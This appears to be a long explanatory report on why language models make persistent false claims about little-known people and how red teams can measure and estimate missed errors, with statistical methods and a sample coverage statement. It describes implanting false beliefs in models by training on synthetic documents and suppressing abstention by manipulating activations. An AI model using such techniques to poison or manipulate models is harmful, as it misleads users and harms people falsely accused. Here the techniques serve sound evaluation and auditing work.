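Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with three techniques:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to convince the model of the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Editing: a program called AlphaEdit changed the parameters that link a subject to an object, for example to make 450°F instead of 350°F the usual temperature for baking a cake.
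- Document training: a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true. The researchers trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

They then tested how deeply each fact was implanted. To test generality, they gave the model tasks where the fact matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they either told the model that its training had included something false or used another model to argue against the fact for four turns. They also used a probe to check whether the model's internal representation of the planted fact resembled those of true or false statements.

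Editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents worked best, although its success depended on how plausible the fact was. The last column below comes from a stricter probe on a smaller model that held 20 false and 20 true planted facts at once.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
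|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | model usually kept it | missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | model usually kept it | missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | model usually kept it | detected them |
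| Blatant error | gravity follows an inverse cube law | model often gave it up | detected them |

Like the events in the top rows, the accountant's conviction is plausible, and hardly anything in the training text contradicts it. Models kept asserting such facts when challenged, often citing details from the synthetic documents. Making a model reason for longer had almost no effect, so telling a chatbot to think harder about the conviction probably wouldn't help. However, the planted events were newsworthy, and the results may differ for claims about private people.

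Models usually adopted a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it. Mentioning respected institutions, rather than invented ones or none, made no clear difference. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Varied documents helped the model apply the fact in related tasks but barely changed its answers to direct questions, so a model can repeat a claim reliably without applying it elsewhere.

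This suggests that a single satirical article would rarely create a persistent false claim unless many other pages repeated it, and that those pages wouldn't need to look trustworthy. But I wouldn't rely on the document counts.

The counts come from briefly training a finished model further. Many of the planted facts had to displace something the model had already learned, which a false claim about an unknown accountant would not have to do.

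### Why obscure people attract errors

A model can also make false claims when its training data contains no false documents. The lower bound by Kalai and colleagues ties the error rate to the share of facts that appear once in training, and it extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays: five of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two accountants. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose subject appears only once, here two of ten, or 20%. This rate is also an estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The reasoning is that a text in which many people appear only once is probably missing many others.

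About 20% of the birthdays stated by a model that imitates this kind of text will therefore be for people missing from its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nearly all of those statements will be wrong. The errors are mostly about these missing people, and the number of singletons only indicates how many such people there are.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

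$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $E$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and $N$ is the number of training statements. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. At the same singleton rate, the lower bound falls to about 8% minus $\delta$ with one million statements, and it guarantees nothing with only ten statements.

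The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The first stage of training pushes models towards calibration, but later stages can undo it. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large $\delta$, so the theorem doesn't imply that a finished chatbot must make false claims.

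Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by training very simple models on lists of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varying the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate). As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration also got worse, which helps explain why the error rate stayed below the singleton rate.

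These models predicted each item only from the one before it, so they made errors by joining pieces of true facts. For example, they could give a film the year of another film in the same genre. Conflated claims about people also join pieces of true facts.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that simple counts from the training data are enough to estimate a model's error rate if the model is well calibrated. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can make these counts.

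### Why one falsehood recurs

The singleton rate doesn't explain why a model repeats one particular falsehood. A fully calibrated model with no information about a birthday would spread its answers over the whole year, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's.

Calibration limits how common persistent false claims can be. If a fully calibrated model makes each claim in a set in 95% of conversations, about 95% of those claims are true. Finding far more than 5% false would mean the model is miscalibrated. Miscalibration is quite possible, since OpenAI's data show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

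To find out what causes delusions (confident errors), Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities, so nothing the models had learned earlier could affect the answers. They mixed false answers into the training data and varied the proportion of false answers and how well those answers agreed with one another.

Delusions rose quickly with the share of false data when the false answers agreed, but the effect was weaker when they were scattered. The paper isn't consistent about whether delusions rose slowly or fell in the scattered case, but either way the models made many errors without settling on one. Ten web pages that all accuse the accountant of fraud should therefore do more lasting harm than ten pages with ten different accusations.

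Some delusions appeared even without false data. On average, each had 27 other training questions that resembled it and had the same answer as the delusion. The model seems to have given an answer that was right for the similar questions. Xu and colleagues removed close matches and trained the model again:

| Training data | Wrong answers | Delusions, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% | 0.7% |
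| Without the similar questions | 3.8% | 0.1% |

They chose what to remove after seeing where the delusions were, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. Removing the same number of random questions would have been a useful comparison. Still, the result makes it plausible that the accountant's supposed conviction came from accurate reports about other accountants with similar names.

Commercial models make related mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short biographies that fit two similar scientists except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. With web search off, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. For many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

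Their explanation is that a common association can outweigh a rarer but decisive detail. In one of their examples, the model has to identify a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". It may still choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi because Einstein's name appears so often with the theory. This would produce the same error every time. But the models had to choose between two names, whereas an open question about an accountant doesn't suggest a wrong candidate.

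The sampling software can make an error even more stable. Badhe and colleagues note that common settings discard unlikely tokens, often including the correct answer to a question about a rare fact. One such setting keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 90%. If the wrong employer has a probability of 92% and the right one 5%, only the wrong one remains, and the model names it in every conversation instead of in 92% of them.

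### Why the model answers at all

A model that has learned nothing about the accountant could say so instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a guess with a 12% chance of being right scores 0.12 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing.

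They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points and the 12% guess has an expected score of

$$0.12 - 0.88 \times 9 = -7.8$$

Some developers now measure abstention separately from knowledge. *Jais 3* (2026) does this for its own Arabic-centred model family and for other models. When the Jais 3 models couldn't answer a factual question correctly, they mostly abstained. Most of the other open models tested, and two of three leading commercial ones, nearly always guessed.

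Penalties should reduce chance errors more than persistent ones. If the model gives the accountant's conviction a probability of 95%, asserting it still has an expected score of 0.5 points at the 90% threshold.

Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether they answer or abstain. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler signals called features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active for familiar names, such as LeBron James, and others for unfamiliar ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the smaller model decline almost every question about unknown entities. The model had declined to describe Wilson Brown, but it made up facts about him when the researchers strengthened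 the familiar-name feature.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and topics suppress it. The model answered that Michael Jordan played basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

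The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

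People may therefore be at the greatest risk when a model recognizes their name but has learned little about them. An accountant who shares a name with a famous footballer could be in this group. This is a guess, but testers could check it by comparing a model's errors about accountants with and without famous namesakes.

The evidence for the mechanism has limits. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their interventions had to be strong to have an effect. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

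Later work shows that a model can contain a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. A probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly before the models began answering. Yet in 2,520 answers, the models declined twice and hedged once.

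Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. A strict judge, which also penalized answers that were cut short, marked all five of the largest model's answers correct for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient judge passed 33. Smaller models often identified the athlete correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models and found that components in earlier layers push towards answering, while those in later layers push towards abstaining, often too weakly. On average, the models still leaned towards an answer on 27% of unanswerable questions. This looks like the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, where declining is the default. But Lindsey and colleagues used unfamiliar names, while the questions in this study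 had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document.

Developers could use such signals to make a model abstain whenever a name is unfamiliar. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that this would withhold more answers about little-known people and organizations. For the accountant, an abstention is better than an invented conviction, though it also withholds what the model has right. The same paper warns that manipulating activations can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. Testers could use this, as well as abliterated copies, to see what an open model would claim if it didn't abstain.

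### Using planted facts to score a search

Planted facts could also measure a search method's recall, the share of existing false claims that it finds. A test might work like this:

1. One team invents 200 accountants and companies. For each, it writes a short reference biography and a false claim that the biography contradicts or doesn't support.
2. The team trains an open model on documents that contain the biographies and the false claims, and keeps an unchanged copy for comparison.
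3. It measures each claim's assertion rate in fresh conversations and sets aside the claims that didn't take hold.
4. A second team receives the model, the biographies and a fixed budget. The 200 names are hidden in a list of 20,000, and nobody tells this team which names matter, how many there are or what kinds of claim to look for.
5. The first team counts how many planted claims the second team reports.

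The third step is essential because training on documents sometimes fails to implant a belief, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions. The paper adds that checking whether the training worked requires much the same methods as finding out what an ordinary model believes.

Suppose the model learns 160 of the 200 planted claims and the second team finds 96 of them. Recall is 96/160, or 60%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Breaking recall down by topic would be even more useful. If the team found 70 of 80 claims about careers but only 26 of 80 about crimes, it probably used too few prompts about legal trouble.

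The documents for 200 facts would be affordable. Slocum and colleagues paid $16 to $80 for the 40,000 documents behind each fact, so 200 facts would cost $3,200 to $16,000, plus training. But they put only 40 facts into one model, half of them true, and it is unclear whether 200 would interfere with one another.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a possible shortcut, in which one training run teaches a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as if it had learned the fact in training. On some tests this works nearly as well as training on each fact separately, but on others it works less well. The second team would have to use an interface that hides the prompt, since otherwise it could read the list of planted facts.

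It is unclear whether anyone has run a blind test like this for claims about people or organizations. Slocum and colleagues asked about facts they had planted themselves, which shows how firmly a model holds a claim but not whether a search would find it. Their stricter probe is somewhat closer to a blind test because it was tested on identifying false statements about topics left out of the probe's training, though someone still had to supply the statements.

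Recall on planted claims may also differ from recall on natural ones. Several things could make planted claims easier to find:

- Without precautions, document training makes a model bring up the planted fact in reply to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by marking the synthetic documents and mixing in ordinary web text.
- Thousands of documents turn an invented accountant into a familiar name, so the model is less likely to abstain.
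- Synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, which may leave traces that a probe can detect.

Other differences make planted errors harder to find than natural ones. Adaptive searches look near errors they have already found, which helps when natural errors cluster by profession or subject but not when the planted errors are 200 unrelated claims. If a model has confused a real person with a namesake, a checker may also be able to trace the false claim to that namesake, which isn't possible for a planted claim about an invented accountant.

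The first team can reduce these differences by varying the number of documents, so that the model makes some claims in nearly every conversation and others only in reply to certain questions. It could also plant the cause of an error instead of the error itself. For example, it could train the model on accurate documents about two accountants with the same name, only one of whom has a fraud conviction, and see whether the model attributes the conviction to the other. Any false claim would then arise much as natural conflations do, but the team would still know where to look for it.

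## Estimating how many false claims a search has missed

A red team that has found 180 false claims about accountants can't tell from that number whether there are 200 in total or 2,000. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and some of their methods need only the records that a search already produces.

A search has three kinds of coverage, which the team should report separately:

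- coverage of entities: the share of the relevant people or organizations that it tested;
- coverage of kinds of claim: the share of possible subjects, such as employers or convictions, that its prompts could bring up;
- coverage of errors: the share of the existing persistent false claims that it found.

Suppose a team tests a model's claims about 20,000 of 100,000 accountants and finds 60% of the false ones. If false claims are equally common about the other 80,000, the team has found 12% of the total (0.2 × 0.6). The percentage of possible kinds of false claim that the team checked for is harder to calculate, because nobody has a complete list of them. The team can at least publish the list of topics it asked about.

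### Who is on the list

No statistical method can correct for people who had no chance of selection, so an estimate is valid only for the sampling frame. Wikidata is the obvious frame because it is large and free, but it omits most living people. According to Ghosh and colleagues, people make up only about 10% of its 113 million entities. That is about 11 million people, many of them dead, while more than 8 billion people are alive. Wikidata also has only about one woman for every five men.

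On average, only 43% of the entities sampled from each layer of the GPT-4.1 crawl were in Wikidata. Other lists omit different entities.

| Sampling frame | Who is missing |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | nearly everyone whom editors don't consider notable |
| Company register | most sole traders and informal associations |
| Electoral register | children, most foreign residents, and people who never registered |
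| Professional register | people in unregulated jobs, and former members |
| Names from a crawl | anyone the model doesn't mention unprompted |

A team can combine several lists, but it then has to remove duplicates or correct for them, because a person on two lists has two chances of being selected.

The gaps are probably worst where models make the most mistakes. Badhe and colleagues report that models handle history worse for regions and communities whose records were digitized late or unevenly. Testers also need digital records to build a list, so the same communities will be the hardest to sample.

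### Giving each person the right weight

A random sample from a long list will contain few well-known people. To compare people by popularity, a team can divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. It then has to weight the results, because a person in a small group had a higher chance of selection than a person in a large one. If $y_i$ is 1 when the model makes a persistent false claim about person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is that person's chance of selection, the estimated number of people affected is

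$$\hat F = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here is a made-up example with a list of a million people and a sample of 1,000 from each group.

| Group | People on the list | Affected, out of 1,000 sampled | Each sampled person represents | Estimated number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10,000 | 10 | 10 people | 100 |
| Moderately known | 90,000 | 30 | 90 people | 2,700 |
| Little known | 900,000 | 80 | 900 people | 72,000 |

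In the sample, 120 of 3,000 people are affected, or 4%, which would mean 40,000 people on the list. The weighted estimate is 74,800, or about 7.5%. The unweighted figure is too low because little-known people make up 90% of the list but only a third of the sample.

Equal samples from each group are good for comparing the groups but less good for estimating the total, which here has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Drawing 3,000 people at random from the whole list would reduce the margin to about 0.9 points, but only about 30 of them would be well known.

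Wikipedia page views can't measure the popularity of people without a page, so a team might count the web pages that mention each person instead. A poor measure makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the team samples randomly within each group and uses the right weights.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a team draws 3,000 people at random from a list of a million and finds no false claims. If the true share of affected people is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

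$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

So the list could still contain 1,000 people about whom the model makes a persistent false claim. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after $n$ tests without a hit is about $3/n$. To lower the limit to one person in 100,000, the team would have to test 300,000 people without a hit.

If the test detects only a share $h$ of the errors, the upper limit rises to about $3/(nh)$. For example, if planted facts show that a procedure finds 60% of false claims, and it finds none among 3,000 people, the upper limit is almost 1,700 affected people per million.

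The standard margin-of-error formula fails in this situation. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, describe a sample of 30 triples that were all correct, from a database in which only 90% were. The usual formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if the sample had ruled out any error. They recommend the Wilson interval, which never shrinks to nothing. For a sample of $n$ without errors, its upper limit for the error rate is

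$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 30 triples the limit is 11.3%, so the interval includes the true error rate of 10%.

Both limits assume that each test is independent, but five claims about one accountant are not, since a model that has confused her with somebody else will probably get several of them wrong. Marchesin and Silvello correct for this by dividing the sample size by

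$$1 + (\bar m - 1)\rho$$

where $\bar m$ is the average number of claims per person and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors about the same person go together. If a team checks five claims about each of 600 people and $\rho$ is 0.3, its 3,000 claims are worth only about 1,360 independent ones. A sample without errors can't show what $\rho$ is, so the team would have to take the value from an earlier test.

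### Checking the claims that a judge let through

These corrections come from research on the accuracy of knowledge graphs, which are knowledge bases viewed as networks of entities. The methods estimate what share of the triples in a large database is true without checking them all. Crawling a language model produces the same kind of database, so the methods carry over almost unchanged.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, studied how to use checkers' time efficiently. Before checking a claim about Michael Jordan, a person has to work out whether it concerns the basketball player or the computer scientist. In their tests with film data, identifying an entity took about 45 seconds and checking each claim took another 25. To reduce the number of entities checkers must identify, they select entities with a probability proportional to their number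 of claims, then check a few random claims about each. Checking 178 claims about 24 entities this way took 1.4 hours, while checking 174 claims about 174 entities took 3.53 hours, with nearly the same margin of error. Identifying obscure people and checking claims about them would take much longer.

*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, a 2026 case study, applies this kind of sampling to programs that match names in a text to entries in a database. A similar check would show how often a crawler puts facts about two namesakes in the same entry.

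Checking the sample with language models instead of people would be cheaper but could bias the estimate badly. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, tested four models as judges on facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 52% of the true facts and rejected 82% of the false ones. Counting the facts it accepted would give an accuracy estimate of about 47% for the data, when 85% of the facts were true.

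The models' verdicts work better for sorting the entities into strata before people check a random sample. The models' mistakes make the strata less useful but don't bias the estimate. Stratifying this way reduced the cost of human checking by 11% to 54% compared with sampling without strata or with strata based on the number of triples per entity.

A team can use the same idea to estimate how many false claims its judge has missed. Suppose a crawl produces a million claims about accountants, and a judge model flags 100,000 of them. People then check 500 random claims from the flagged group and 500 from the rest.

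| Judge's verdict | Claims | False, out of 500 checked | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 150 | 30,000 |
| Not flagged | 900,000 | 10 | 18,000 |

The judge missed about 18,000 of the 48,000 false claims, or 38%, although only 2% of the claims it did not flag are false. The Wilson interval for the number of missed claims is about 10,000 to 33,000. A team that checked only the flagged claims would not know that so many others existed. The estimate excludes any false claims that the crawl did not record.

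### Comparing two searches

If two teams search the same list separately, the overlap between their results indicates how many false claims both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

Suppose the first team finds 120 false claims and the second finds 90, of which 30 are on both lists. The first team has found 30 of the second team's 90 claims, or a third. If it has also found a third of all the false claims, the total is 360. In general, if the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ claims and have $m$ in common,

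$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 90}{30} = 360$$

Together the teams have found 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different claims, or half of the estimated total. The estimate is fairly uncertain because the overlap is only 30 claims, and its 95% interval is about 270 to 440.

The calculation assumes that claims on one team's list are no more likely than other claims to be on the other team's list. This assumption is usually wrong because some errors are easier to find than others. The following made-up numbers would produce almost exactly the same results.

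| Errors about | Existing errors | Found by team 1 | Found by team 2 | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | 250 | 100 | 75 | 30 |
| Little-known people | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,250 | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The formula still gives 360, but 1,250 errors exist. Both teams do well with famous people, and the high overlap there hides how few errors they have found about little-known people. Calculating the two groups separately would reveal the problem. The teams have found 35 errors about little-known people with no overlap, so they have probably found only a small part of what exists.

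Shared blind spots are worse, because separating the groups doesn't help. If neither team asks about legal trouble, both will miss the accountant's conviction, and the estimate won't include it. Teams should therefore use methods that are as different as possible, such as open requests for one and questions about specific relations for the other. But they shouldn't divide up the names, because if one team concentrates on accountants and the other on lawyers, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

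False alarms can also make the estimate too high. If a fifth of the claims that only one team found turn out to be true, the first team is left with 102 false claims and the second with 78, and the estimate drops from 360 to 265. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same claim before they compare lists.

Published overlaps between crawls allow a rough calculation of this kind. In Giordano and Razniewski's repeated crawls about ancient Babylon, two crawls of 100 names each would share about 36 names if none were in Wikidata, and about 68 if all were among the most popular. The formula then implies that the two crawls together would have found 59% of the obscure names but 89% of the popular ones. These figures are for names rather than false claims, and both are probably too high because every crawl used the same model, prompt and starting point.

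### Counting the claims found only once

A single search can provide similar information if it records how many times it found each claim. The singleton rate, applied earlier to training text, can also be calculated from these records.

I. J. Good published the underlying method in 1953. It came out of work with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If $f_1$ is the number of claims seen once and $n$ is the total number of sightings, the chance that the next sighting is of a new claim is about

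$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a team asks a model about people drawn at random from a register and sees false claims 400 times. These include 180 different claims, of which 100 appeared once and 40 appeared twice. The chance that the next false claim will be new is about 100/400, or 25%.

The ecologist and statistician Anne Chao developed an estimate of the total number, which also uses $f_2$, the number of claims seen twice. If $S$ is the number of different claims seen, the estimated total is

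$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 180 + \frac{100^2}{2 \times 40} = 305$$

This is a cautious estimate of the minimum. If some claims are much harder to bring out than others, the true number will be higher.

Chance errors can make both figures meaningless for persistent claims. A model that invents a new employer for the accountant in every answer produces many claims seen once, which raise both figures. The team should therefore test each claim in fresh conversations before counting it. If 70 of the 100 claims seen once fail this test and all the others pass, the chance of a new claim falls to 30/330, or 9%, and the estimated total falls from 305 to 121.

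It is better to count the separate searches in which a claim appears, each using a new random selection of names and wordings, than to count every repetition. Asking the same question about the same accountant ten times may produce ten sightings of the false claim that she was convicted, but these give no information about errors concerning other people.

### KnowSum and the facts a model hasn't mentioned

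Li, Xin and colleagues (*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, 2025) used a refined version of this method, called KnowSum, to estimate how many theorems and diseases a model could name. For theorems, they asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20. They checked the names against reference works, discarded the invalid ones and counted how often each remaining name appeared.

The next step predicts how many new items would appear in $t$ times as many further requests. In its simplest form, the prediction is

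$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

where $f_3$ is the number of items seen three times, and so on. For $t = 1$ this works quite well. For $t = 100$, the number of items seen twice is multiplied by 10,000, so a tiny change in the counts would change the prediction enormously. KnowSum therefore gives the later terms less weight and ignores all but the first six to ten.

| Model and subject | Seen | Estimated total |
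|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, theorems | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o, theorems | 702 | 1,189 |
| Llama 3 70B, diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, diseases | 763 | 763 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimated totals reverse the order because more of GPT-4o's theorems were rare.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were close, but they extended to at most three times as many requests as the visible part. The totals in the table assume 100 times as many, which nobody has checked. The totals also rose when the prompt was clearer or asked for longer lists, so they are estimates of what one prompt would eventually produce, and a different prompt might produce more.

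KnowSum discards false answers, which are the ones that matter here. A team could instead keep only the claims that a checker has shown to be false, though many claims about accountants would remain undecided.

### Forecasting accusations too rare for a test

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that then answers millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the model's behaviour at the larger scale from the small test. Their method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the share of answers to that prompt that show a particular behaviour. For a false accusation, this is the prompt's assertion rate.

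1. Draw test prompts at random from the kind that users will send, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to prompts that are too rare to appear in the test.

If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches, the straight line means that

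$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants that come from the fitted line. Each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose each prompt asks whether a different person has been in legal trouble, and suppose one prompt in 100 produces a false accusation in at least 0.1% of answers, while one in 1,000 does so in at least 1%. As this rate $Q$ rises from 0.1% to 1%, $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again for each further tenfold step gives a forecast of at least 4.6% for one prompt in 10,000 and at least 13% for one in 100,000.

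Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. In a search for persistent claims, that would be the share of people whom the model accuses more than half the time. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, which is still useful when a test has found nothing.

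However, the experiments used instructions for making dangerous substances and multiple-choice questions on topics like avoiding shutdown. False claims about people may not follow the same line. A model might accuse most people once in 10,000 answers, but accuse a few who share a name with a criminal nearly every time. The line can't predict those cases if the test includes none of them.

The method also depends on the test prompts resembling what users ask. Measuring small probabilities can take a lot of computation, which Jones and colleagues mostly avoided by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence from the model's token probabilities. When they had to sample answers, they needed 100 to 500 for each prompt.

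Their paper includes a forecast of the chance that a behaviour appears at least once, which is less relevant to persistence. If a model has a 0.01% chance of making a false accusation in each of 100,000 conversations, at least one accusation is almost certain, but it would be a chance error.

### What researchers have tried so far

Researchers have used only some of these methods on claims that a language model makes about entities.

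| Method | Closest published use |
|---|---|
| Sampling by stratum or entity | accuracy of knowledge graphs; a simple version in the audit of GPT-4.1's claims |
| Rule of three | general statistics |
| Capture–recapture | animal populations |
| Good–Turing and related estimates | theorems and diseases that a model can name |
| Forecasts from the highest probabilities | dangerous instructions and multiple-choice questions |

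The audit of GPT-4.1's claims comes closest. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention weighting the layers of the crawl by size, but weighting would probably have made little difference because accuracy was similar in every layer. They estimate the share of recorded claims that were false, but not how many false claims the crawl missed.

None of these studies estimates how many persistent false claims about people or organizations a search has missed, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such an estimate. The formulas for estimating the number of missed errors are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that they work on this problem.

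### Counting people, questions or harm

Even a perfect search could lead to very different headlines. In the earlier example with a million people, the model makes persistent false claims about 7.5% of them. Suppose users ask about each well-known person 1,000 times a year, each moderately known person 10 times a year, and each little-known person once every two years.

| Group | Questions a year | Questions about affected people |
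|---|---|---|
| Well known | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Moderately known | 900,000 | 27,000 |
| Little known | 450,000 | 36,000 |

Only 1.4% of the questions concern somebody about whom the model makes a persistent false claim. A company could truthfully report that figure while 74,800 people are affected. The figure is misleading for the accountant, who may lose a job because an employer asks the model a single question about her.

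Weighting by harm would account for this, but someone has to decide how many wrong birthplaces are as bad as one invented conviction. There is no obvious answer, and a team could choose the weights to suit its conclusion. It seems better to report serious accusations, other damaging claims and harmless mistakes separately, with the number of people affected by each.

### The privacy cost of looking

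To test whether a model falsely accuses private people, a team has to send its developer thousands of names with questions about crimes, and the developer may store them. If web search is on, a search company may also receive them. If a product suggests questions based on what others have asked, a large test could add "fraud" to the suggestions for an innocent accountant's name.

The results are more sensitive than the questions. A file of people's names and a model's accusations against them would be very damaging if it leaked, and readers might not notice that the accusations were false. European data protection law also restricts who may process information about criminal convictions.

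A team can avoid sending the names to anyone by running an open model on its own computers, but most commercial chatbots can't be run this way. Asking people for consent is fairer, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, so the results might apply only to volunteers. Invented names avoid the problem entirely and show how readily a model makes things up about unfamiliar names, but they can't show which real people it has confused with criminals.

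A reasonable compromise is to draw no more names than the estimate requires, store names separately from answers, delete both after checking, and publish only totals for groups large enough that nobody can guess who is in them. If the team confirms a serious false claim about somebody, it should probably tell that person, and it should decide how before the test begins.

### A model coverage statement

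A red team can put most of this on one page. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | The version available on 1 November 2026, with default temperature and reasoning effort, and with web search and memory off. |
| Frame | The 100,000 accountants on a national professional register on 1 October 2026. |
| Strata | 2,000 people with at least 50 web pages that mention them, 18,000 with 5 to 49, and 80,000 with fewer. We drew 1,000 at random from each group. |
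| Prompts | Twelve English wordings: four about who the person is, four about their career and four about legal trouble. None presupposes an accusation. |
| Samples | Five answers to each wording, or 180,000 in all, and 60 new answers to test each suspicious claim. |
| What counts | A false claim about a crime, disciplinary offence or bankruptcy that appears in at least half of the new answers to one of the three groups of prompts. |
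| Result | We confirmed such claims about 2, 9 and 6 people in the three strata. Weighted by the size of each stratum, this is about 650 of the 100,000 accountants, or 0.65%. |
| Interval | 380 to 1,230 people at 95% confidence. This covers only the uncertainty from sampling people. |
| Judge error | People checked every answer that the judge model flagged. They also checked 1,000 random answers that it hadn't flagged and found no missed accusations, so it may have missed accusations in up to 0.3% of those answers. |
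| Missed errors | A second team made open requests about the same 3,000 people and found 12 such claims, of which we had found 8. This suggests that we found about two thirds of the claims, which would raise the estimate to about 970 people, or more if both teams have the same blind spots. |
| Unsettled claims | The model made damaging claims about 11 other people that we could neither confirm nor refute. The estimate leaves them out. |
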